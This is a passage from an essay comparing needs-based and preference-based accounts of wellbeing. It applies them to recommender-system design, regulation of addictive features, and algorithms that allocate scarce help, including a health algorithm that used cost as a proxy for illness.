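Some cultural relativists object that autonomy is a Western preoccupation and that relatedness matters more in collectivist cultures. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being* explains that, if they are right, autonomy should do more for wellbeing in the West than in the East. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. People whose needs were better satisfied had higher wellbeing, and *A Validation Study of the Work Need Satisfaction Scale* recounts that culture did not change the strength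 of the relationship. The relationship also did not depend on how much the participants wanted the needs satisfied. This last finding particularly supports needs theorists, since a preferentist would expect people to benefit more from getting something the more they want it.

In a study by Church and colleagues, participants in Japan, China, Malaysia and the Philippines reported lower satisfaction of their needs, on average, than non-Asian participants did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because people in one country can have less of something than people in another and still benefit from it just as much.

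The evidence has weaknesses. Chen's participants had an average age of about 20, so the study provides little evidence about older people. The questionnaires may also not separate the three needs everywhere. The Korean validation study reports a high correlation between competence and autonomy among working adults, so the two scales may partly measure the same thing. *Being as Having, Loving, and Doing* (2024), which proposes a universal theory of wellbeing based partly on needs, acknowledges that the overwhelming majority of the research behind the theory comes from North America and Europe.

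In a 2011 paper, Louis Tay and Ed Diener used a much broader sample, of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, from the Gallup World Poll. The poll asks about things such as food, shelter, safety, social support, respect and control over one's own time. In every region of the world, people who had more of these things had higher wellbeing. But the needs did not form the strict order that the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed, in which people satisfy basic needs before higher ones. Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that people could report good relationships even when they lacked some basic necessities or safety.

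Food and shelter were most closely related to how people rated their lives overall, while social support and respect were most closely related to good feelings. A system that ranked needs by their effect on wellbeing would therefore rank them differently depending on which measure of wellbeing it used.

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, using 12 questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. People answered each question with a number from 0 to 10, and a person's flourishing score is the average of their answers. The table shows how much scores differ between some groups.

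| Comparison | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and unemployed people looking for work | 0.69 | 0.09 (Kenya) | 1.50 (United States) |
| Married and divorced people | 0.49 | 0.10 (Argentina) | 0.92 (Israel) |
| People who attend religious services more than once a week and people who never do | 0.81 | 0.15 (India) | 2.33 (Hong Kong) |

In each row, the first group scores higher in every country, but the smallest gaps could be due to chance. Other patterns reverse in some countries. Married people score higher than single people in most countries, but 0.39 lower in India and 0.35 lower in Tanzania.

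In the same study, adults who recalled childhood abuse scored 0.34 lower on flourishing than those who did not, after the researchers adjusted for other circumstances such as family finances and childhood health. This is roughly a fifth of the typical spread of scores within a country, and the association appeared everywhere the researchers asked about abuse. It fits well with Doyal and Gough's view that a secure childhood is a universal need. But people who are unhappy now may remember their childhoods differently, and something the survey did not measure might explain the association. VanderWeele and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain it if that factor made an absence of abuse and higher flourishing each about 1.74 times as likely.

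### What correlations can show about need

A correlation with wellbeing at most suggests that having something is better than not having it, not that people need it. If a strong correlation proved a need, the table would give a better case for needing religious services than for needing a job, which few needs theorists would accept. Religious people may have more social support, or people may be more likely to attend services when their lives are going well. Even if the services themselves help, people who never attend still score 6.86 on average, so most of them seem to avoid serious harm.

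Surveys can also miss a real need, and they are least likely to detect it in the places that meet it best. Everyone who answers a questionnaire has enough oxygen, so the results can't show that oxygen makes people more satisfied. Similarly, a survey would hardly detect the need for clean water in a country where nearly everybody has it.

Comparisons between countries are harder still to interpret. Kenya's average flourishing score is 7.28, Sweden's is 7.10 and Japan's is 5.89, although the Scandinavian countries do better on Gough's measures of need satisfaction. The scores don't justify concluding that better hospitals would do more for the Japanese than for Kenyans, because people can adapt to deprivation and cultures may differ in how readily people rate themselves highly.

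The results also depend on what researchers ask. India ranks 19th of the 22 countries and territories on the full flourishing score but 12th without the two questions about financial worries. Tay and Diener's main measure of how people rated their lives was Cantril's ladder, on which people place themselves between the worst and best possible life for them. A later analysis of the Global Flourishing data gives its main finding in its title, *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*.

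Following the same people over time can help researchers find out whether having more friends makes people happier or happier people make more friends. The Global Flourishing Study does this, but *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 62% of the first participants completed the second annual survey. The figure ranged from 23.5% in Hong Kong to 90.5% in mainland China, which joined the study late. The researchers give more weight to remaining participants who resemble those who dropped out, but the two groups may still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

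The surveys make it hard to believe that needs are entirely local, since a few of the same things are associated with wellbeing almost everywhere. But they do not show how much of each thing is enough. To set a minimum for sleep, a designer would learn more from studies of how people drive after five hours of sleep than from any correlation between sleep and life satisfaction.

### What one person needs

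Even with a perfect list of human needs, the app would still have to determine whether this woman is short of sleep tonight. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that nobody can simply feel what they need, though people often talk as if they could. On a long country walk, Al sees a pub and says he needs a drink. He feels thirst and infers the need from it. If he knew that his medicine caused thirst, he would have no reason to draw that conclusion. Someone with a stomach injury may feel a strong urge to drink when drinking would do harm.

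McLeod compares needs to medical conditions because both have signs and symptoms, and people learn about both by inference or from somebody who knows. A pain in the knee shows that something is wrong, but not whether the knee needs exercise or surgery. People usually know best whether they need a drink, but a doctor may know that a patient needs dialysis when the patient does not. McLeod suggests that the idea of felt needs may appeal to some people because it would make everyone the expert on their own needs, and so remove the worry about paternalism. The idea's appeal is not evidence that it is true.

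Outsiders also misjudge people's needs. An app might classify the woman as lonely because she watches alone every night, when she needs an hour without company after a day of looking after her mother.

To infer a need reliably, a system has to know what people in general require, what signs this person shows and whether anything unusual about them gives those signs another explanation. In the woman's case, research shows how much sleep people need. The signs might include how long she sleeps, how alert she is the next day and whether she drives to work. A night shift, an illness or a new baby might also explain them.

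An example with invented numbers shows what the extra data can add. Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 users sleep so little that it harms them. The app flags everybody who often watches after 1 a.m. It finds 80 of the 100, but also flags 180 of the other 900, many of whom work late and sleep until noon. Only 80 of the 260 flagged users, or 31%, need more sleep. If the app can also read alarm times and sleep records from smartwatches, it might reduce the false alarms from 180 to 20, so that 80% of the flagged users need more sleep. Removing the last 20 might require medical records.

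Greater accuracy therefore leaves people with less privacy, and the facts that would correct a system's mistakes are often the most sensitive. To avoid Al's possible mistake about his thirst, an assistant would have to know what medicines he takes. A company that collects such facts to help people could also use them to sell things or leak them by accident.

A designer can reduce this problem by letting people correct the system without explaining themselves. The app could offer everybody a midnight stop and let anyone change the time. A night worker could then move the stop to the morning without telling the company why. Human and Watkins also point out that needs can be measured without turning them into numbers, so a designer could learn a good deal by interviewing a few volunteers instead of monitoring everybody.

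Revealed preferences have a privacy advantage here, because a system can follow them using only a record of clicks. Informed preferences lack this advantage, because to estimate what the woman would want if she knew how the late nights affected her, the app would have to know how they affect her and how much she cares.

### Asking people what they need

People could also help identify their own needs, as Fraser proposed. Hamilton has worked out in detail how a country might do this. The state would carry out frequent, detailed censuses of how people live. Once a year, citizens would discuss and declare their needs in district assemblies. Each assembly would elect a counsellor for two years to press its case with the national government. Every ten years, citizens would spend a month reviewing the constitution, including policies on transport, the environment and property. Throughout, the state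 would give priority to vital needs such as water, shelter and adequate nutrition.

Hamilton wants local people, not theorists, to supply the details, which helps with Soper's dilemma. A video company could borrow parts of this plan by showing a group of users the research on sleep, letting them argue about the app's default stopping time and asking them what its designers had overlooked. Night workers and carers would probably have things to add.

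But this brings stated preferences back in. In Hamilton's scheme, people discuss their needs with others, but each individual "always has the final word" on her own true interests. If the woman listens to everybody and still says that five hours is plenty, either her answer stands or she doesn't have the final word. Hamilton recognizes that people may also declare a need for something they only want. Or they may fail to mention a need because they have adapted to going without. The women in Andhra Pradesh who had felt no anger about their lack of clean water might not have asked an assembly for it.

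Hamilton's priority for vital needs would probably have protected those women, but only because water was already on the theory's list of such needs. Hamilton also expects people to keep disagreeing, and wants a state with the power to settle their disputes. A democratic state, unlike a video company, can at least claim that its citizens gave it this power.

Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by asking the woman "Have you nodded off at work this week?" instead of "Would you like more sleep?" The first question is about a sign of a need rather than a preference, and she can answer it better than anyone else. She is also the best judge of whether a film or a bath helps her to relax. But knowing these things doesn't make her an expert on whether five hours of sleep is enough to drive safely. If she reports nodding off at the wheel and still prefers to keep watching until 2, the designer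 knows both what she needs and what she wants, but has to choose between them.

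## What each view implies for recommender systems

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each person sees, such as the next video or the first post in a feed. When its designers decide what counts as a good recommendation, they favour wants or needs, though they seldom describe the decision that way. Much of the decision consists of choosing which user actions to count and how much weight to give each.

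### How platforms rank a feed

The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), an experiment on the social network Bluesky, describes how the researchers selected and ranked posts. They collected new posts, filtered out spam, bots and hate speech, and labelled the rest, for instance as political or toxic. They then estimated which posts each user was most likely to engage with, and ranked them.

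To order the candidates, a platform typically predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,x)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,x),$$

where $P(a\mid u,x)$ is the probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on seeing post $x$, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. In April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

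Suppose the woman's video app has three candidates at 9 p.m. The numbers are invented.

| Video | Chance she finishes it | Chance she comments | Chance she would call it worth her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller episode | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Angry political clip | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Cookery lesson | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.8 |

The predictions about the viewer stay the same, but the top video changes with the weights. If finishing has a weight of 1 and commenting a weight of 5, the political clip ranks first with 1.6 points. If the company stops counting comments, the thriller ranks first with 0.8. If it then adds her likely opinion of the video with a weight of 2, the cookery lesson ranks first with 2.1.

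Viewing data can show how likely a user is to comment, but not how much weight a comment should have. A company might adjust the weights until people spend the most time in the app, or until most of them come back the following week. But someone still has to decide that the company should increase time spent or return visits.

If nobody asks users whether they regret a video, regret has a weight of zero in the ranking score. Lost sleep is harder to include, because no single video causes it. If the designers subtracted the same sleep penalty from every ten-minute video, their order would not change and the top one would still play. Sleep could make a difference only if the system also scored the option of stopping, or if a rule outside the ranking ended the session.

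### From clicks to welfare

People who build recommender systems usually defend them as a way of finding out what users prefer and giving them good items. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a moral defence, because it judges the systems by their effects on welfare and takes welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. The defence works only if users' choices show what they prefer and getting what they prefer makes them better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of either condition. They think it mostly makes vague appeals to economic theories that decades of behavioural research and philosophy have contradicted, and they question whether recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

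The usual tests of a recommender don't examine either step. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* explains that they rely on measures such as click-through rates, which assume that users' behaviour accurately shows how satisfied they are. A system that correctly predicted that the woman would watch until 2 a.m. would score perfectly. The system also influences the behaviour it predicts, since she may watch thrillers just because they are at the top of her feed.

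A preferentist can accept all this and still treat preferences as the target. Khosrowi and Beck want better foundations for recommender systems, and a theory of informed preferences might provide some of them. A company could also stop making claims about welfare and say only that it lets people have what they choose, much as Sugden might defend a market. That defence suits a search box better than a feed, where the company picks the next video and the user's only choice may be to stay.

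### Why more viewing can mean less value

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows how far engagement and value can diverge, even when a company cares only about its users' welfare. In the model, a user has a forward-looking self and an impulsive self. A video has an average value of $v$ to the forward-looking self, but to watch it the user gives up $W$, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. After each video, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it, but the user still gives up $W$ to watch each one. Each video also has a probability $p$ of appealing to the impulsive self, which then starts the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

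If she opens the app, the expected number of videos, $T$, and their net value to the forward-looking self, $S$, are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In each formula, the first term covers the videos she wanted and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. If $\mathbb{E}[S]$ would be negative, the forward-looking self doesn't open the app at all. With $v=2$ and $W=1$, the formulas give these results:

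| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Videos watched | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her considered interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If sessions grow from five videos to eight, a company cannot tell from session length alone whether its videos have become better or just harder to stop watching (more "moreish"). If it keeps making them more moreish, a user will watch more until she gets no net value from the app, and then she will quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximizes viewing always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

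Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that as $p$ rises from 0 towards 1, the average value of a video rises from 2 towards 3. Her viewing time and the benefit she gets from it then both increase until $p$ is about 0.55. Above that, she watches more but benefits less, and at about 0.9 the benefit is gone. Session length therefore doesn't show whether watching more is increasing or reducing her benefit.

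The model gives no weight to any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the extra videos, which a hedonist would surely count.

Companies can reasonably reply that people come back to what they value. The model partly supports this, because the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something, and in the model she would return even if that gain were close to zero. In practice, people also open apps out of habit, as the phone experiment by Allcott and his co-authors suggests, or because everyone they know is there, like the students who wished TikTok did not exist.

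### Asking people about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

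The engagement algorithm selected tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading its selection, but also slightly happier. They wanted its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18 standard deviations), but they wanted its tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), so engagement ranking does not completely ignore what people want.

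The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. A feed based on stated preferences can therefore give readers what they say they want and still narrow their view of politics.

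The test put stated preferences at a disadvantage because each feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked roughly half of them. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from their opponents. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. But that tie-break came from the researchers' view of what is good for society, not from the participants' ratings.

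### Changing the feed

Milli and colleagues measured people's reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. Other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks or months. For example, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more with X (by 0.14 standard deviations), but switching in either direction did not significantly affect wellbeing.

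Switching to the algorithm made people more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, but those who switched off it did not change back. This is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving it. A chronological feed of accounts that someone chose to follow may therefore still reflect an algorithm they no longer use.

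Replacing platforms' ranking algorithms with ones designed to be better has had modest results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election, using a browser extension that rearranged feeds for up to six months. One ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible sources.

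Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day. The rankings had no detectable effect on wellbeing or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A smaller experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), showed that changing how much partisan hostility X users saw over a week could make their feelings about the other party warmer or colder. Ranking can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents, but these results don't show that it makes their own lives better.

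The most encouraging result comes from the Bluesky experiment, in which about 2,000 users spent eight weeks around the same election with an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or one that reduced the influence of the most extreme accounts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people with the less extreme feed said they enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement feed. One of the researchers, William Brady, added that people did not leave the new feed out of boredom. Although the experiment is good evidence about enjoyment, it is weak evidence about whether people would have stayed, because participants were required to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

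A feed designed to protect people can make them worse off. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid rude and hostile posts from some of their 664 participants for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of harmless posts from another group had no such effect. The most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greatest for people who saw many posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are organized by topic.

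This is one fairly small experiment, but it is a serious warning to needs theorists. The filter was based on a plausible idea of what is good for people, yet it seems to have left them with less company. A needs theorist can answer that company is also a need, so the designers protected the wrong one. That is probably right, but nobody would have learned it without measuring the results. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling hostile posts and letting users decide whether to open them.

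None of these experiments tested a way to get people to go to bed. The browser extensions also worked only on desktop computers, while a person who watches until 2 a.m. may well be using a phone. The experiments found no effect on average wellbeing, which counts against large claims for better ranking but provides little evidence about a rule that ends the session.

### Four designs for one feed

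The woman's video app could use any of four designs, or a combination of them.

| Design | What the company measures | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, watch time, comments and return visits | The company, through the weights | Rewards videos that are hard to leave |
| User surveys | A sample of users' answers, from which a model predicts everyone else's | Users who answer, and the company that writes the questions | Few people answer, and their answers may favour their own side |
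| User-set controls | The topics, values and limits that she selects | She does, from the company's menu | Most people may never open the menu |
| Needs floor for sleep | Late-night use, alarm times or reported tiredness | Whoever sets the minimum, such as the company or a regulator | Misjudges night workers, or protects one need at the expense of another |

A recommender that optimizes for engagement fits the view that revealed preferences are the right target. It is cheap, works reasonably well for familiar everyday choices, and needs no theory of what is good for the user, though the company still makes a value judgment when it decides how much weight to give each type of engagement.

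Surveys come closer to informed preferences. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) shows how designers can borrow social scientists' measurement methods for this purpose. The wording of the questions matters a great deal. Between 11 p.m. and 2 a.m., the woman could watch 18 ten-minute videos, call each of them worth her time and still regret the evening. To learn about that regret, a company would have to ask about the whole evening as well as the individual videos, preferably the next day.

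Controls give users the most authority. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) presents a system that re-ranks a Twitter feed by the user's own values. In one test, 141 people completed a values questionnaire and then judged which of two feeds contained more content reflecting one of their top values. This tests whether a control works as labeled, which is essential if people are to use it deliberately, but not whether using it is good for them. Bluesky gives people more control by letting them choose among thousands of feeds made by other users and developers.

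People may not use the controls they are given. X offered a choice of feeds in 2023, and 76% of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. They may have preferred it, or never thought about it. The company's choice of default therefore considerably affects what people see, even when they can change it.

A needs floor is the only one of the four designs that would protect the woman's sleep even if she had never thought about it. The app could still rank videos by her survey answers, but turn off autoplay and hold back notifications at the hour when her sleep would fall below the minimum. The floor would not improve an angry or worthless feed at 3 in the afternoon.

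The views therefore disagree more about when the app should stop offering videos than about how it should rank them. A defender of informed preferences and a needs theorist could both accept using surveys to rank videos, giving controls to anyone who wants something different, and having the app stop by default at night. They would still disagree about whether an informed adult may turn off the nightly stop.

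### The law on addictive design

Regulators have focused more on the features that keep people watching than on how companies weigh comments against clicks. EU regulators rely on the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, the European Commission objected to infinite scroll, which it thought could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

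In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, it wants their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion. In November, the Commission turned to ranking itself and told TikTok to change its For You feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It was particularly concerned about young people and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see content that can damage their mental health. This finding is also preliminary, and Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that real reform will require binding rules.

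In the United States, the pressure has come partly from juries. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In June, a judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Another case against Meta, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion, began in August, according to Hutchinson's *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (2026).

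The European findings and the Los Angeles verdict both concern harm to health or wellbeing, so they are closer to a needs theory than to a view on which satisfying preferences is enough. But they work as constraints, leaving companies free to pursue engagement as long as they avoid the harm. A preferentist could also make the Commission's complaint about autopilot, because a person on autopilot may not be doing what she would choose if she stopped to think.

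Critics dispute the evidence of harm. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of addiction behind the US verdicts. It also argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as design defects to get around Section 230, the law that generally protects American platforms from liability for what their users post. The scientific objection is serious for lawsuits that depend on a diagnosis, but it matters less for rules about autoplay, because people can have trouble stopping without being addicted. Kleinberg and colleagues make this distinction too, since their moreish videos don't change the user the way an addictive drug does.

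Their model also gives regulators a reason to be selective, because the effect of autoplay depends on what plays next. A host can keep refilling a bowl of salad without the harm that comes from refilling a bowl of chips. A general ban would stop autoplay for a lecture series as well as for clips that are hard to stop watching. A narrower rule would require companies to turn autoplay off by default at night, and adults who wanted the next lecture could still turn it back on.

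## What each view implies for systems that allocate scarce help

When a video app turns off autoplay for one viewer, the other viewers lose nothing. But a hospital programme with one free place, or a housing agency with one empty flat, can't help one person without turning others away. Organizations that hand out scarce help increasingly use software to rank possible recipients, often with need as the official criterion. So whether the system should serve needs is mostly settled before the designers start. They still have to choose among several ways of deciding who is most in need.

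### One place, three applicants

Suppose a clinic has one place on a rehabilitation programme. The clinic scores each applicant's shortfall, which is the gap between their current health and the level that counts as enough, and estimates how much the place would reduce it.

| Applicant | Shortfall now | Reduction from the place | Shortfall afterwards | Asks most insistently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
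| X | 8 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The clinic picks X if it helps the worst-off person first, Y if it seeks the greatest reduction in shortfall, and Z if it goes by the strongest stated preference. Two people who agree that the clinic should allocate by need can still disagree about whether it should pick X or Y.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out objections to both of their rules. Helping the worst-off first can spend everything on people whose condition hardly improves. Going for the greatest reduction consistently favours people who respond well to treatment, and may do nothing for someone who is very ill and expensive to help. The philosopher Roger Crisp defends a compromise that gives extra weight to gains by needier people. One version scores each applicant by

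$$\text{priority}=g\times s^{k},$$

where $g$ is the reduction, $s$ is the shortfall now and $k$ sets how much being worse off counts. With $k=0$, only the reduction matters and Y wins by 4 to 2. With $k=1$, Y still wins, by 20 to 16. With $k=2$, X wins by 128 to 100. The winner changes when $k$ reaches about 1.47, and nothing in the idea of need says which side of that number the clinic should be on.

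The compromise also lets many small needs outweigh a large one. With $k=1$, helping Z scores 2, so a cheap service that helped eleven people like Z would score 22 and outrank giving Y the place. Crisp would leave out trivial needs until the clinic has dealt with serious ones, but he admits that the outcome then depends entirely on where the line between trivial and serious falls.

A clinic could instead try to leave people as equal as possible, which again favours X. But if the place suited only Z, filling it would widen the gap between the best-off and worst-off applicants from 6 to 7, so a clinic that aimed only for equality would leave it empty even though Z would benefit.

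Help that can be divided raises the same problem. In the encyclopedia's example, one person is 1,000 kilocalories a day short of an adequate diet, another is 500 short, and there are only 600 to share. Dividing the food in proportion to need gives them 400 and 200, which leaves them 600 and 300 short. Giving them 550 and 50 leaves each 450 short. The encyclopedia concludes that no rule is uniquely defensible when there isn't enough to go round, and that seems right. An instruction to "allocate by need" rules out Z but doesn't settle which rule to use, so whoever writes the software has to choose one.

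A preferentist need not support Z either. Insistence is poor evidence of how much somebody wants a thing, and if the clinic rewarded it, everybody would insist. Willingness to pay would favour the rich, and willingness to queue would favour people with free time. The preferentist needs to know whose preferences the place would satisfy most, which requires the common scale between people that Harsanyi's approach also depends on. All three applicants want the place, so even perfect knowledge of each person's preferences would not show which of them should get it.

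### The bottomless pit

Helping the worst-off first can mean giving all of a programme's places to one person. Suppose more places become free and X can take them too, but each place after the first reduces X's shortfall by only 0.1. After the first place, X's shortfall is 6, which is still larger than Y's, so X gets the next ten places before the two are level. The eleven places together reduce X's shortfall by 3, while a single place would have reduced Y's by 4.

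A standard objection to giving needs priority is that meeting them could absorb resources without limit. Critics call this the bottomless-pit objection. Medical research adds to the problem by producing new treatments that could do a little more for the very ill. If needs also create duties across borders, the unmet needs of the rest of the world would exceed any one country's budget.

Needs theorists usually reply that needs don't have to come before everything else, and that how much a need counts can depend on the resources available and the burden that meeting it would place on other people. This is sensible, but it gives up the strict priority that made needs attractive in cases like the London ring roads. A health service could keep strict priority for a short list of needs, such as emergency care, and weigh costs against benefits for the rest.

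The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used preferences to set the limit. He asked what health insurance people would buy if they didn't know what medical needs they would have. More cover would leave them less money for everything else, so they would buy only so much, and Dworkin thought the state should provide the level most people would choose. His proposal is a better way to set the budget than any list of needs. An allocation system rarely has to set the budget, because somebody else has already fixed the number of places, but it does have to answer the smaller question of when to stop giving them to X.

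### A health algorithm that predicted costs

All these rules assume that the clinic has measured people's shortfalls correctly. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex health needs. Patients it selected could get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

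The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared the scores with the patients' medical records. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. Those above the 55th went to their own doctor, who could consider enrolling them.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function.

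The algorithm did not use race. Its makers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year, and it did that about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. Predicting costs more accurately therefore meant reproducing this gap more closely.

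Cost is a flawed proxy for illness because, like a viewing history, it records what people did with the options they had. A patient who can't reach a doctor costs little and so appears healthy. The proxy is still appealing because sicker people do cost more on average, and the insurer already has the figures.

To test how much the choice of proxy mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

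| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the original algorithm's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, which are not available to an algorithm in advance, so the table better shows what a different proxy can achieve.

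Doctors' judgment made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%. This is worrying for hospitals that rely on human review to catch a bad proxy.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build a better measure of health into a later version.

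In May 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule against discrimination in federally funded health programmes. HHS has told providers that the rule covers tools used to predict risk or allocate resources. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) reports that providers had until May 2025 to comply, and that political uncertainty surrounds whether the government will enforce the rule. Even full enforcement would not guarantee that a tool measured need, because one that underestimated everybody's illness equally might well pass.

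### Who is worst off and who gains most

An algorithm that predicts illness perfectly would still choose X over Y. Health systems that use such tools assume that the sickest patients will also benefit most from extra care. If that is true, choosing the sickest patients and choosing those who would benefit most lead to the same decisions. Researchers have tested similar assumptions in other programmes.

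*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studies a programme in rural Kenya run by the charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded. The programme gave about $1,000, roughly three-quarters of an average household's yearly spending, to households with thatched roofs. The researchers randomly chose which villages received the money. They surveyed households 9 to 31 months after payments were due to begin and used data on 4,749 of them.

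A machine-learning model used 16 facts about each household, such as its size and main possessions, to predict how poor it would be without the money and how much it would gain with it. The researchers compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, and some households were in both. Without the money, consumption per person was 45% lower in the poorest half than in the half that gained most. But the money raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most than in the poorest half. The trade-offs for income and assets were smaller but in the same direction.

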